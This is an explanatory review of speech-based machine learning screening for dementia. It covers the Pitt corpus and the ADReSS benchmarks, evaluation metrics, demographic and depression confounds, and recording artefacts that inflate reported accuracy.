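# Screening for cognitive decline with machine learning on speech: evaluation standards, reproducibility and overstated accuracy

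## How does a computer judge cognition from speech, and which recordings has it learned from?

Speech-based screening for cognitive decline uses software to estimate, from a short recording of someone talking, whether that person may have dementia or a milder impairment that sometimes precedes it. Researchers record patients and healthy people, turn each recording into numbers, and train a machine learning model (a program that derives its decision rule from examples) to tell the two groups apart. Recording a few minutes of speech is cheap and easy to repeat, while a full diagnosis takes long cognitive testing and sometimes a brain scan.

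*Artificial Intelligence, speech and language processing approaches to monitoring Alzheimer's Disease* (de la Fuente Garcia, Ritchie and Luz, 2020) reviews 51 studies published from 2000 to 2019. Nearly all reported promising results, but very few had any follow-through in clinics. *A Systematic Review of NLP for Dementia* (Peled-Cohen and Reichart, 2024) covers 242 papers that apply language-processing software to dementia. More than half dealt with detection, but the reviewers knew of no text-based classifier in real-world use.

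### The conditions and their effect on speech

Dementia is a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to interfere with everyday activities. Many diseases cause it. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Dementia* (2026) reports that 57 million people had dementia in 2021 and links 60–70% of cases to Alzheimer's disease. In Alzheimer's, two proteins, amyloid and tau, build up in the brain. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) is a measurable decline that leaves a person able to live independently. Lanzi, Saylor and colleagues note in *DementiaBank* that some people with MCI never progress to dementia, and some have no identifiable disease.

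Alzheimer's disease often impairs language early, as well as memory. Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, divide speaking into forming a message, choosing and ordering the words, and moving the muscles that produce the sound. Early and middle-stage Alzheimer's disease mostly disturbs the choice of words. Speakers pause to search for a word and settle for something vaguer, such as "the thing you write with" instead of "pen", or "she" when they have not mentioned a woman. Listeners describe this as empty speech, which is grammatical but short on content. In the later stages, the message itself may become incoherent.

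Several studies have measured these changes. Lanzi and colleagues describe a comparison of 19 people without dementia who carried a gene mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease and 21 relatives who lacked it. The carriers mentioned fewer of the things in a picture. A larger study followed 200 healthy adults and 64 with early MCI for two years. Content and fluency declined faster in the MCI group, though vocabulary measures did not differ. *Acoustic Speech Analysis in Alzheimer's Disease* (Saeedi, Hetjens and colleagues, 2024) pooled 11 studies with 386 patients and 614 controls (participants without the condition). Patients spoke more slowly, and breaks in the voice were about 12 percentage points more frequent. These are differences between group averages, but a screening tool has to judge one person at a time, and many healthy people pause a lot while many patients do not.

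### From a recording to a verdict

The process starts with a speaking task, and each task strains different abilities. The most common is picture description, in which the speaker describes a drawing aloud. The drawing is usually the "Cookie Theft" scene from a test for aphasia (language loss after brain damage), which shows a boy reaching into a cookie jar while his mother washes dishes. Healthy people take roughly two to five minutes, according to the review *Connected Speech in Neurodegenerative Language Disorders*. Since everyone describes the same scene, a scorer can count how many of its elements each speaker mentions. However, Lanzi and colleagues note that the samples are short and findings from them may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

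Verbal fluency tasks ask a person to name, for example, as many animals as possible in a minute. Story recall asks the speaker to retell a short story immediately and again after a delay. Ng and colleagues favour it for finding MCI because it makes demands on memory while still limiting what the speaker can say. Conversation is the most natural source of speech but the hardest to compare between people, since nobody controls the topic. *Assessment of Language Impairments Towards Identifying Markers for Early Diagnosis* (Espinoza and Martella, 2026) reviewed 109 studies, of which 40 used picture description, 33 personal stories, 23 verbal fluency and only 8 conversation.

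The next steps are easiest to follow in a deliberately simple system described in *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*. Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) built it as a baseline for ADReSS, a benchmark of 156 speakers matched for age and sex. The software finds the stretches in which someone is talking, cuts them into segments of at most ten seconds (about 25 per person), removes steady background noise and evens out the volume. The system has two versions, which differ after this point.

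One version uses only the sound. A program computes features, which are numbers that describe each segment, such as its pitch, its loudness and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds. The smallest general-purpose set has 88 features and the largest has 6,912. A simpler set of 13 mostly measures how long the stretches of speech and silence last. A classifier, the part of the system that makes the decision, then uses the features to label each segment "patient" or "control", and the person gets the label that most segments received. The share of segments labelled "patient" can also serve as a risk score, and majority voting is then the same as a threshold of one half.

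The other version works on a transcript. Luz and colleagues computed 34 measures from transcripts typed by people, including utterance length, the ratio of different words to total words, and the proportions of nouns, pronouns and other parts of speech. The sound version correctly labelled 30 of 48 speakers who were not in the training data (62.5%), and the transcript version 36 (75%).

A practical tool needs automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns speech into text, because manual transcription is too slow. A transcript from this kind of task reads like "there's a young boy, uh, going in a cookie jar", and engineers commonly remove repetitions and very frequent words before analysis. Peled-Cohen and Reichart warn that this clean-up may delete the signs of dementia that the classifier needs. One analysis reported in the review *Noninvasive automatic detection of Alzheimer's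 disease from spontaneous speech* found that patients tended to use the filler "uh" more often than controls and "um" less often.

Newer systems rely less on hand-designed features. A neural network already trained on huge amounts of text or audio converts the recording or transcript into an embedding, a long list of numbers that have no plain meaning individually. A classifier then takes the embedding as its input. Peled-Cohen and Reichart cite reported accuracies of around 85% for the classic methods common before 2017 and above 90% for later systems using transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models. Researchers have since also used large language models, either asking them for a judgement directly or taking embeddings from them. Nearly all of the best accuracies Peled-Cohen and Reichart cite come from one collection of recordings.

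### The Pitt corpus

In 1983 the US National Institute on Aging funded a research programme at the University of Pittsburgh to learn which early signs best identify Alzheimer's disease and which predict its course. The programme was not designed for machine learning. According to *The Natural History of Alzheimer's Disease* (Becker, Boller and colleagues, 1994), it recruited volunteers through a geriatric clinic, notices to local doctors, and messages on radio and television. Between March 1983 and March 1988 it enrolled 319 people: 204 with a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, 102 controls and 13 special cases. Participants had to be over 44, with more than seven years of schooling and no history of stroke, epilepsy, alcohol abuse or major psychiatric illness, although a real screening programme would see many people with those histories.

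The final group of patients averaged 18.4 on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point paper test of cognition, while the controls averaged 29.1. The patients were also older (71 against 64 on average) and had about two years less education. A model trained on these people's speech learns to separate established dementia from good health, which is easier than detecting the first slight decline.

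Interviewers recorded participants at yearly visits. The recordings are now in DementiaBank, a section of the online speech archive TalkBank. DementiaBank lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia (mostly probable or possible Alzheimer's disease) and 85 people whose diagnosis is unknown. Its sound files are noise-reduced copies of older recordings. Participants took a long series of language tests, but the archive has verbal fluency, story recall and sentence construction only for the dementia group. Describing the Cookie Theft picture is the only task available for both patients and controls, which largely explains why so much of this research uses a single drawing.

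Pitt dominates the field because it offers audio, careful transcripts, diagnoses and test scores for a few hundred people, and researchers elsewhere can obtain it. Lanzi and colleagues count more than 250 publications that use it. Most of the alternatives are smaller. The newer Delaware collection began with 20 controls and 33 people with MCI, and Lu, another collection listed by TalkBank, has 16 controls and 26 people with dementia. Pitt's wide use also skews the field towards English. In Espinoza and Martella's review, only 13 of 109 studies included native speakers of other languages.

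Two papers that use the Pitt corpus may analyse different people. In 2022 the organisers of a data challenge at the health-AI workshop W3PHIAI reported that researchers typically use 242 recordings of 99 controls and 257 recordings of 169 patients. Of those patients, 148 have the firmer diagnosis of "probable" Alzheimer's disease. Ten of the controls later received a dementia-related diagnosis. A research team therefore has to decide whether to keep the less certain patients, whether to drop those ten controls, and whether to use every visit or one per person. These choices produce different datasets, which the organisers gave as a reason why results are so hard to compare.

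### Training, testing and overfitting

Developers divide their speakers into a training set, whose recordings and labels the program uses to set its rule, and a test set, on which they check that rule. They need separate test speakers because a model can overfit, meaning that it learns accidental patterns in its training data that do not hold for new people. For example, the ADReSS training set has 108 speakers, and one common set of acoustic features describes each speaker with 6,373 numbers. With so many more numbers than speakers, some weighted sum of the features will almost always sort the speakers perfectly, even if the labels were assigned by coin toss. De la Fuente Garcia and colleagues warn that a model tested on its own training data is likely to score very well and then drop sharply on new speakers.

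When data are scarce, setting aside a large test set leaves little for training, so researchers often use cross-validation. They split the speakers into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been the test set once. In leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, each part is a single speaker. Luz and colleagues trained on 107 of the 108 people, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this 108 times.

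They also held out the 48 speakers mentioned above for a final test, and the results differed noticeably from those in cross-validation. Among the models using the 6,373 acoustic features, the one that did best in cross-validation copied the label of the most similar training example. Its accuracy was 57.4% in cross-validation but 45.8% on the held-out speakers, which is worse than guessing. The model that Luz and colleagues chose as their baseline improved from 56.5% to 62.5%. With 48 test speakers, each person accounts for about two percentage points of accuracy, so differences of this size are unsurprising.

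### Reading the scores

Most performance figures come from counting right and wrong answers. Suppose a tool assesses 100 people, of whom 40 have dementia, with these invented results:

| | Tool flags | Tool clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with dementia | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Controls | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, which in this example is (30 + 54) / 100, or 84%. It can make a tool look better than it is, since one that cleared everyone would score 60% here without detecting any cases.

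Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags (30 of 40, or 75%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag (54 of 60, or 90%). Lowering the threshold on the risk score raises sensitivity and usually lowers specificity, because the tool then flags more people both with and without the condition.

The F1 score combines sensitivity, which machine learning papers call recall, with precision, the share of flagged people who really have the condition. Precision here is 30 of 36, or 83%, a figure that would fall if dementia were rarer among the people tested. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

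F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall) = 2 × (0.833 × 0.75) / (0.833 + 0.75) ≈ 0.79

The 54 controls whom the tool rightly cleared appear nowhere in this formula.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on any single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table gives only a range for the AUC. There are 40 × 60 = 2,400 possible pairs of a patient and a control. In 30 × 54 = 1,620 of them, the tool flagged the patient and cleared the control, so the patient has the higher score. In 10 × 6 = 60 pairs, it cleared the patient and flagged the control, so the order is wrong. The order in the other 720 depends on the underlying scores, so two tools with identical tables could have AUCs as different as 0.675 and 0.975.

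A simple test that needs only a stopwatch and a pencil is a useful baseline for judging machine learning on speech. The W3PHIAI organisers cite a 2004 study in which people named as many animals as they could in a minute. A cut-off of 15 animals separated Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 96%.

### Where the label comes from

Each of these scores measures agreement with a label assigned to each speaker. In most datasets the label is a clinical diagnosis. At Pittsburgh, participants counted as patients if they had a history of progressive decline and an abnormal mental status examination, after doctors had looked for other causes. Pathologists examined the brains of 50 patients after death and found Alzheimer's disease in 43, so the initial diagnosis was right in 86% of these cases. Taking the years of follow-up into account raised the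 accuracy to 91.4%.

Diagnosis is no more accurate in large modern samples. Trudel, Therriault and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior cortical atrophy and logopenic variant primary progressive aphasia are more specific*, compared diagnosis with autopsy in 6,363 people. Among those diagnosed with probable Alzheimer's dementia, 58% to 80% had Alzheimer's changes in the brain, depending on how strictly the researchers defined them.

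Recording the wrong type of dementia matters less for a tool that detects dementia of any kind, because the patient still has dementia and their speech will usually reflect it. Saeedi and colleagues advise reading their own results as a comparison of people with and without dementia, since few of the studies they pooled are likely to have confirmed Alzheimer's disease biologically. Such misdiagnoses are a serious problem for a product that promises to detect Alzheimer's specifically. MCI labels are a harder problem still, because clinicians vary considerably in diagnosing it.

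Some researchers use a test score as the label instead. The W3PHIAI organisers suggested that MMSE scores above 24 are typical of healthy people, 21 to 24 may indicate MCI, and 21 or below suggests dementia. Scores can conflict with diagnoses, as with a man in his early fifties in the ADReSS training set who has a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease and a perfect MMSE score of 30. A model trained on scores learns to predict a test result, which is only a stand-in for the condition.

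The remaining option is a biomarker, a biological measurement such as amyloid or tau in blood, in spinal fluid or on a scan. Biomarkers identify the disease process more directly, but they cost more, and some people who test positive have no symptoms for a speech tool to detect. Espinoza and Martella report about 75% accuracy for acoustic measures in studies that tried to predict amyloid status.

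Labelling errors limit the accuracy a tool can achieve without reproducing them. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a tool that judged every person correctly would score 90%. A tool that is right about 90% of people, with errors unrelated to the labelling errors, would score 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. To score 98%, a tool would have to reproduce most of the clinicians' mistakes. That could happen if it picks up whatever misled them, or if information about the test speakers has leaked into training.

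### One task, very different results

Published accuracy figures for separating Alzheimer's patients from healthy controls range from about 60% to nearly 100%. Espinoza and Martella give a range of 80% to 98%, compared with 71% to 80% for separating people with MCI from controls, and 67% to 76% for studies that relied on acoustic measures. Better models and hand-typed transcripts explain part of the spread, but results vary widely even within a single corpus. The earlier Pitt results that Luz and colleagues collected ranged from 64% to about 82%. The study with the highest figure used a selection from 370 acoustic and linguistic features. With all 370, its accuracy was 58.5%.

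## Are the patients and the healthy controls comparable?

Some of that spread comes from differences in the participants. Luz and colleagues pointed out that the earlier Pitt studies with higher accuracies than theirs used patients and controls who differed in age and sex as well as in diagnosis. Differences between the groups other than the condition itself are called confounds. Speech varies with age, sex, schooling and mood, and training favours any feature that separates the groups, whatever its cause.

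### How far age alone can go

Suppose the patients in a study average 75 years and the controls 67, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 8 years in both groups. Pick one patient and one control at random. The difference between their ages averages 8 years and has a standard deviation of √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3. If ages follow a bell curve, the patient is the older of the two with probability Φ(8 / 11.3) ≈ 0.76, where Φ is the normal distribution function. That probability is the AUC of a test that consists of asking for a date of birth. The general formula is:

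AUC = Φ(d / √2)

In this example, the groups' mean ages differ by one standard deviation (d = 1). With equal numbers of patients and controls, flagging everyone over 71 would correctly classify 69% of participants.

A speech model usually isn't given the speaker's age, but voices change with age, so its score can still depend on age. If patients are on average one standard deviation older than controls, and a model's score correlates 0.6 with age within each group and reflects nothing else, its AUC is Φ(0.6 / √2) ≈ 0.66. The model would look like a weak detector of impairment.

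Gaps of this size are easy to find in published studies. *Diagnostic utility of speech-based biomarkers in mild cognitive impairment* (Jafari, Andrew and Rockwood, 2025) lists the average ages in 54 studies. In four of them, by Tóth and colleagues, by Kleiman, by Loizou and Pantzaris, and by Ambrosini and colleagues, the MCI group was six to ten years older than the controls. The review gives no standard deviations for age, so the fourth column below assumes a standard deviation of 8 years.

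| Study | Mean age, MCI | Mean age, controls | AUC from age alone | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tóth and colleagues (2018) | 73.8 | 64.1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Kleiman (2024) | 76.6 | 68.3 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Loizou and Pantzaris (2023) | 82.7 | 74.3 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Ambrosini and colleagues (2024) | 82.8 | 76.5 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On that assumption, two of the four speech analyses did worse than age alone would have. The other two did better, though it is unclear how much age contributed to their results. But age does not explain everything. In a study by Roark and colleagues (2011), listed in the same review, the groups averaged 89.3 and 88.8 years, and the AUC was 0.86.

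In the Pitt corpus, too, the patients tend to be older than the controls. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, break down its 552 picture descriptions by age band. People aged 75 or over made 38% of the patient recordings and 8% of the control recordings. Age band alone separates patients' recordings from controls' with an AUC of about 0.71.

De la Fuente Garcia and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a study of 40 people with a reported accuracy of up to 93.8%. A quarter of its controls were between 20 and 60 years old, while every patient was over 60. In the more recent *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels* (2026), the dementia group was also older than the others. The paper argues that age is unlikely to explain all of the gain, because the improvements also appeared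 in outside datasets with different demographics.

### Sex, schooling, language, hearing and the route into the study

Sex strongly affects the voice, but patients and controls often differ little in their share of women. Women make up 66% of the patients and 58% of the controls in DementiaBank, by the counts in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking* (2025), so sex alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54. Sex can still concentrate a model's errors in one group. In *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments*, Jeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find depression among people with MCI. The classifier used formants, the vocal tract resonances that shape vowels, and these differ between men and women. Of its 48 false alarms, 43 were recordings of women. Specificity was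 0.91 for men and 0.62 for women.

Education affects vocabulary and test performance, and the Pitt patients had about two years less of it than the controls. Matching for age and sex does not remove this difference. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Cognitive Impairment from Passive Smartphone Sensing* (2025), which used phone data instead of speech, had groups roughly matched for age and sex, but the impaired participants had about two more years of education than the controls. A model that used only demographic details did better than random guessing.

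Differences in first language or hearing between patients and controls can also distort the comparison. Someone describing a picture in a second language may pause more and use simpler words. Someone who hears poorly may misunderstand the instructions, ask for them again or speak louder. Studies most often report age, followed by sex and years of education, so readers often cannot check whether the groups match on first language or hearing.

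Many of these differences arise from how people enter a study. Patients typically come through a clinic because they or a relative noticed a problem, while controls are often volunteers who are well enough and interested enough to take part in research. The groups may then also differ in the medicines they take, some of which dry out the vocal tract, according to the review *Natural Language Processing as an Emerging Tool to Detect Late-Life Depression*. Of the 51 studies that de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues reviewed, only 13 balanced the groups for size, age, sex and education.

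### ADReSS and ADReSSo

Luz and colleagues built ADReSS to remove the most obvious of these confounds, age and sex. They took one recording each from 78 patients and 78 controls in the Pitt corpus, chosen so that every five-year age band had as many male patients as male controls, and as many female patients as female controls. The same balance holds within the training set (54 patients and 54 controls) and the test set (24 and 24). Age and sex therefore barely help to tell the groups apart.

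The two baseline models made different kinds of errors. The sound model, with 62.5% accuracy, correctly classified 18 of the 24 patients but only 12 of the 24 controls, which is no better than chance. The transcript model, with 75% accuracy, correctly classified 15 patients and 21 controls. On the benchmark's second task, predicting each speaker's MMSE score, the root mean square error was 6.1 points from sound and 5.2 from transcripts.

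The matching did not cover education or severity. In the training set, the patients' mean MMSE score was 17.0 (standard deviation 5.5), while the controls' was 29.1 (standard deviation 1.0). If the scores were normally distributed, the MMSE alone would separate these groups with an AUC of about 0.98. This is partly circular, since the original diagnosis relied on a mental status examination, but it shows how far apart the groups are.

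*Pitfalls and Limits in Automatic Dementia Assessment* (Braun, Witzl and colleagues, 2025) predicted dementia in ADReSS with up to 73% accuracy from only age and the number of words spoken by either the patient or the interviewer. Since ADReSS balances age between patients and controls, most of that accuracy must come from the word count. Saying less can be a symptom of dementia, so this does not make the benchmark invalid, but a system with 75% accuracy has shown little beyond what counting words achieves.

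ADReSSo followed a year later, with more speakers and no transcripts. In *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2021) estimated each speaker's probability of being a patient from age and sex, then matched patients and controls with similar probabilities (propensity score matching). Their baseline used automatic transcripts. The best sound model was right for 64.8% of test recordings and the best language model for 77.5%. Combining sound and language gave 78.9%, or 56 of 71 recordings. A second task used 105 separate recordings of patients doing a verbal fluency task to predict whose MMSE score would fall by five points or more within two years, and the best average F1 score was 0.67.

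The 2021 paper reports almost perfect balance in age, but by Sun and colleagues' count of the released recordings, people aged 75 to 80 made 34 of the 122 patient recordings and only 9 of the 115 control recordings. Age band alone separates patients from controls with an AUC of about 0.64. The paper describes 242 files and the released set has 237, but five missing files cannot explain the imbalance. One possibility is that the matching gave some speakers more weight than others, which can balance the weighted averages while the raw counts stay unequal. Anyone who trains on the released files without such weights is still comparing older patients with younger controls.

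### Clear dementia against good health

Even if patients and controls were perfectly matched on demographics, they could still be too easy to tell apart. A doctor rarely needs help to distinguish a person with moderate dementia from a healthy volunteer, and Braun, Witzl and colleagues remark that even laypeople may manage it. Screening has the harder task of finding who needs a full examination among people who have come with a complaint or have noticed nothing yet.

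A tool's sensitivity depends on the mix of severity among the patients. Suppose a tool flags 95% of people with moderate dementia, 80% of those with mild dementia and 50% of those with MCI. Its sensitivity is 92% in a sample where 80% of patients have moderate dementia and 20% have mild dementia, but 56% where 20% have mild dementia and 80% have MCI. Specificity also changes if the controls are people worried about their memory instead of healthy volunteers.

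Sorting speakers into healthy, MCI and dementia groups is difficult. *Classifying Dementia in the Presence of Depression* (Braun, Bayerl and colleagues, 2023) attempted this with recordings of German speakers naming animals and objects. Within a single dataset, the systems' accuracy, averaged over the three groups, ranged from 36% to 62%, compared with 33% for guessing. Of the people with dementia whom the systems placed in the MCI group, half to two-thirds had mild or early dementia.

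The 2025 study shows that a good overall figure can hide poor results in the people who matter most for early detection. It automated the Syndrom-Kurz-Test, a short German test of memory and attention, for 158 patients of a memory clinic in Nuremberg. Some of the test's nine subtests measure how long a task takes, up to 60 seconds, and others count how many of 12 objects the patient fails to recall. The examiner converts the results into a total from 0 to 27, adjusted for age and estimated intelligence. Totals up to 4 mean no impairment, 5 to 8 indicate MCI, and 9 or more indicate dementia. Software transcribed the speech and scored seven subtests by fixed rules. The other two require the patient to move game pieces by hand.

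The correlation between the software's scores and the experts' was 0.77 overall (1 is perfect agreement). It was 0.82 in patients with dementia, 0.78 in those with MCI and only 0.51 in the 68 without impairment.

Part of the gap came from the speech recogniser. In a subtest where patients call out a sequence of letters, unimpaired patients spoke quickly and fluently, and the recogniser produced long strings of repeated text that nobody had said. The correlation in this group was 0.18. Impaired patients paused more, which made them easier to transcribe. The scoring rule for three subtests added a further bias. When the software found no valid letter or number, it entered the worst possible time, 60 seconds, as if the patient had not answered. If the recogniser failed completely, a severely impaired patient could therefore get a roughly correct score and a healthy patient a badly wrong one.

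Human transcripts raised the correlation among unimpaired patients to 0.70, still the lowest of the three groups. The narrower range of true scores among unimpaired patients probably explains part of the remaining gap. Suppose a tool's errors have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the true scores in a sample have a standard deviation of 6, the correlation is 6 / √(6² + 3²) ≈ 0.89. Among healthy people, whose true scores might have a standard deviation of only 1.3, the same tool has a correlation of about 0.40. Including severely impaired people therefore raises the correlation without making the tool more precise.

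Fixing the scoring of individual subtests raised the overall figure to 0.87 and the unimpaired group's to 0.68. Braun, Witzl and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Errors and Compensating for Nonverbal Subtests in Speech-Based Dementia Assessment*, then trained neural networks to correct the scores. The correlation with the experts' total reached 0.95, again for all 158 patients together.

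### Patients with depression

Depression is a particularly difficult confound because it raises the risk of dementia, can be an early sign of it, and can impair thinking in people who do not have it. Jeon and colleagues cite estimates that depression affects about 32% of people with MCI and 7% of older people in general. Depressed speech can also easily be mistaken for impaired speech. According to the review *AI-Based Measurement Tools for Intrinsic Capacity in Older Adults*, cognitive impairment mainly causes slow speech, frequent pauses and poorer grammar and content, while depression causes low energy, a monotonous voice and brief answers. Pitt excluded people with a history of major psychiatric illness, so a model trained on it has few examples for learning to tell the two apart.

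In a 2023 study by Braun, Bayerl and colleagues, 68 of the 160 people in the Nuremberg dataset had some degree of depression. Among the people rated as more impaired than they were, 68% had depression when the classifier used transcripts, 54% when it used sound and 47% when it used features related to emotion. Braun and colleagues conclude that depression plays a major role in these errors.

The paper's counts suggest a weaker conclusion. Only the 77 people without dementia could be rated too high, and 42 of them (55%) had depression. Only the transcript system's errors fell on depressed people more often than chance would predict. The paper also compares the classifiers' dementia ratings directly with the depression diagnoses and finds little sign that the systems were detecting depression instead of dementia.

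Jeon and colleagues recorded 89 Koreans with MCI reading a passage aloud once a year for up to three years, and measured their depression and MMSE each time. After adjustment for age and sex, features describing the timing of speech were associated with depression (p = 0.004, where smaller values mean a result less likely to arise by chance). The association weakened after further adjustment for MMSE (p = 0.066). The change is modest and the sample small, but many dementia tools rely on timing features. Researchers who record only age and sex cannot tell whether these features reflect depression or cognitive decline.

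### What each remedy costs

Matching is the easiest remedy to understand, and it can cover more than age and sex. *Alzheimer's Dementia Detection Using Perplexity from Paired Large Language Models* (2025) used a subset of DementiaBank that was also balanced for education. Matching reduces the amount of data, however. ADReSS keeps 156 of the 552 Pitt recordings, although some of the reduction comes from using each speaker only once.

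Matching also changes who is in the sample. Since the Pitt patients were older than the controls, balancing the groups favours younger patients and older controls. ADReSS has nobody aged 80 or over, although people of that age made 50 of the Pitt patients' recordings, so it cannot be used to check whether a tool gives more false alarms at 85 than at 65. Half the people in a matched sample have dementia, whatever their age, whereas in the population to be screened most people do not have it and it becomes more common with age. A matched sample therefore allows a fair test of whether speech adds information beyond age and sex, but gives a poor estimate of how the tool would perform in a population.

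Statistical adjustment keeps every participant. Researchers estimate how each feature changes with age, sex or education, subtract that change and train the model on what remains. If healthy people's pauses lengthen by 10 milliseconds per year of age, for example, an eight-year gap accounts for 80 milliseconds of the difference between the groups. The effect should ideally be estimated from healthy people, because otherwise the adjustment also removes some of the effect of the disease. The groups also need to overlap. If there are almost no controls over 80, the correction for that age is a guess. Adjustment also removes only the effects of what the researchers measured, as the example of depression and MMSE shows. Related methods exist for neural networks, such as the weight masking in the 2025 DementiaBank study, which aims to remove a confound's influence from the trained network.

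The easiest check is a demographics-only baseline. The researcher trains a second model on age, sex and education alone, tests it on the same people and reports both results. A speech tool with an AUC of 0.80 is much less impressive if the baseline reaches 0.76. This check does not remove the confound, and it misses unrecorded differences, such as hearing, but it would have exposed most of the age gaps described above. Of the 51 studies in the review by de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues, 43% had no baseline of any kind, and the review cites only one that used demographic details alone.

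Recruiting everyone from one clinic can reduce the differences that arise when patients and controls are recruited separately. In the Syndrom-Kurz-Test study, patients with and without impairment came to the same clinic and saw the same kind of examiner. Their average ages were within about a year of each other (73.8, 74.2 and 73.1) without any matching. But women made up half of the unimpaired group and 72% of the dementia group, and average schooling fell from 12.9 to 11.5 years.

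Memory clinic patients without impairment are also unusual, since they came to the clinic for a reason. In the 2023 Nuremberg data, depression was more common among people without dementia (55%) than among those with it (31%). Jafari and colleagues warn that findings from memory clinics may not apply to people living in the community. A tool for general practice or home use needs to be tested on ordinary people from those settings, which is expensive. If 5% of them had dementia, a study would have to record 2,000 people to include 100 with dementia.

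## Is the model responding to the recording instead of the speaker?

Patients and controls can match in age and sex and still differ in how researchers recorded them. If the patients sat in a clinic room with a humming ventilator and the controls in a quiet office, a classifier can score well by detecting the hum. Machine learning researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's small, unconscious movements.

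Recordings contain many possible cues that don't come from the speaker. Microphones pick up some frequencies better than others, rooms have different echoes, and compressed formats such as MP3 discard part of the sound and leave traces of their own. An interviewer may also talk more to a confused patient. These differences can inflate accuracy unless they are equally common among patients and controls. Cross-validation does not expose the problem, because the test recordings come from the same rooms and machines as the training recordings.

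### The silences in the Pitt corpus

In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for such cues in the original Pitt recordings, using one picture description from each participant (168 patients and 99 controls). They used timestamps in the manual transcripts to separate the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and the silences. For comparison, they used ADReSS, ADReSSo and a Mandarin collection in which 120 patients and 173 controls described the same picture. They fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0, a neural network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, by training it further on recordings labelled with a diagnosis, and scored it by five-fold cross-validation.

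With the first 35 seconds of each full recording, the model reached 97.2% on Pitt, compared with 81% on the Mandarin set, 80.7% on ADReSS and 77.7% on ADReSSo. ADReSS and ADReSSo are noise-reduced selections from Pitt, so a gap of more than 16 points was suspicious.

Liu and colleagues then trained the model only on participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech, giving each interviewer clip the diagnosis of the person being interviewed. A model that had learned how patients talk should do badly, since the interviewers were not patients. Their model was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin set. The interviewers' habits cannot explain the Pitt result, because the model never trained on interviewers. It must have used something present in both speakers' audio, and the room and the equipment are the obvious candidates.

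Finally, they trained and tested on silence alone, and accuracy on Pitt rose to 98.9%. The last column below gives the score for putting everyone in the larger group, calculated from the full datasets.

| Dataset | Full audio | Participant's speech only | Silence only | Always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% | 63% |
| Pitt, cleaned | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% | 63% |
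| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 59% |
| Mandarin, cleaned | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% | 59% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | | 56.7% | 50% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | | 61.3% | 51% |

To clean the recordings, software estimated the level of steady noise in each frequency band, muted whatever fell below it, and then scaled each recording so that its loudest moment reached the maximum volume. The cleaning removed most of the advantage on Pitt but barely changed the Mandarin results, which suggests that it did not destroy much useful information about speech.

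The effect also appears without wav2vec 2.0. Simpler classifiers using 6,373 standard acoustic features of the silences reached 80% to 88% on Pitt and 49% to 56% on the Mandarin set.

These results cast doubt on earlier studies that used the raw audio. Liu and colleagues list four: Han and colleagues reported 94.2% accuracy, Ammar and Ben Ayed an F1 score of 91%, Zargarbashi and Babaali 83.6% accuracy, and Fraser and colleagues 81.9%. Sound-only systems on ADReSS and ADReSSo reached between 72.9% and 79.2%. The artefact may not have inflated all four results equally. Fraser and colleagues, for example, also used language features, which hiss does not affect when they are taken from a typed transcript.

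It is often hard to tell which other studies are affected. Sun and colleagues point out that the original and noise-reduced versions of Pitt contain the same recordings, and that papers often do not specify which version they used. ADReSS-M, a 2023 benchmark, has the same speakers as ADReSSo but leaves the audio uncleaned, so it may well have the same bias.

### Pauses, joins and chance

Silence can carry real information about dementia, which is an obvious objection to the silence test. Patients pause more to search for words, and *Acoustic Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease Detection from Spontaneous Speech* (2026) lists more frequent pauses among its candidate markers. A model that used how often and how long someone paused would be responding to a symptom.

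Liu and colleagues removed most of the information about when pauses began and how long they lasted by joining all the silences in a recording end to end and using the first 35 seconds. The joins remain, and a sample made from many short pauses has more of them than one made from a few long pauses. But the Mandarin silences went through the same procedure and gave no useful accuracy, so the joins are unlikely to explain the 98.9% accuracy on Pitt.

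The roughly 60% accuracy that remains after cleaning is stronger evidence of a remaining cue in some datasets than in others. On Pitt, 63.1% is what a program would score by calling everyone a patient, so it is no evidence of a cue. The Mandarin figures are also no better than guessing, though that test used only 65 recordings. On ADReSS, 56.7% is about 85 correct answers out of 150, and guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger on ADReSSo, where the two groups are nearly equal in size and guessing would reach 61.3% on 235 recordings only about once in 600 attempts. The silences in ADReSSo probably still contain some trace of the diagnosis.

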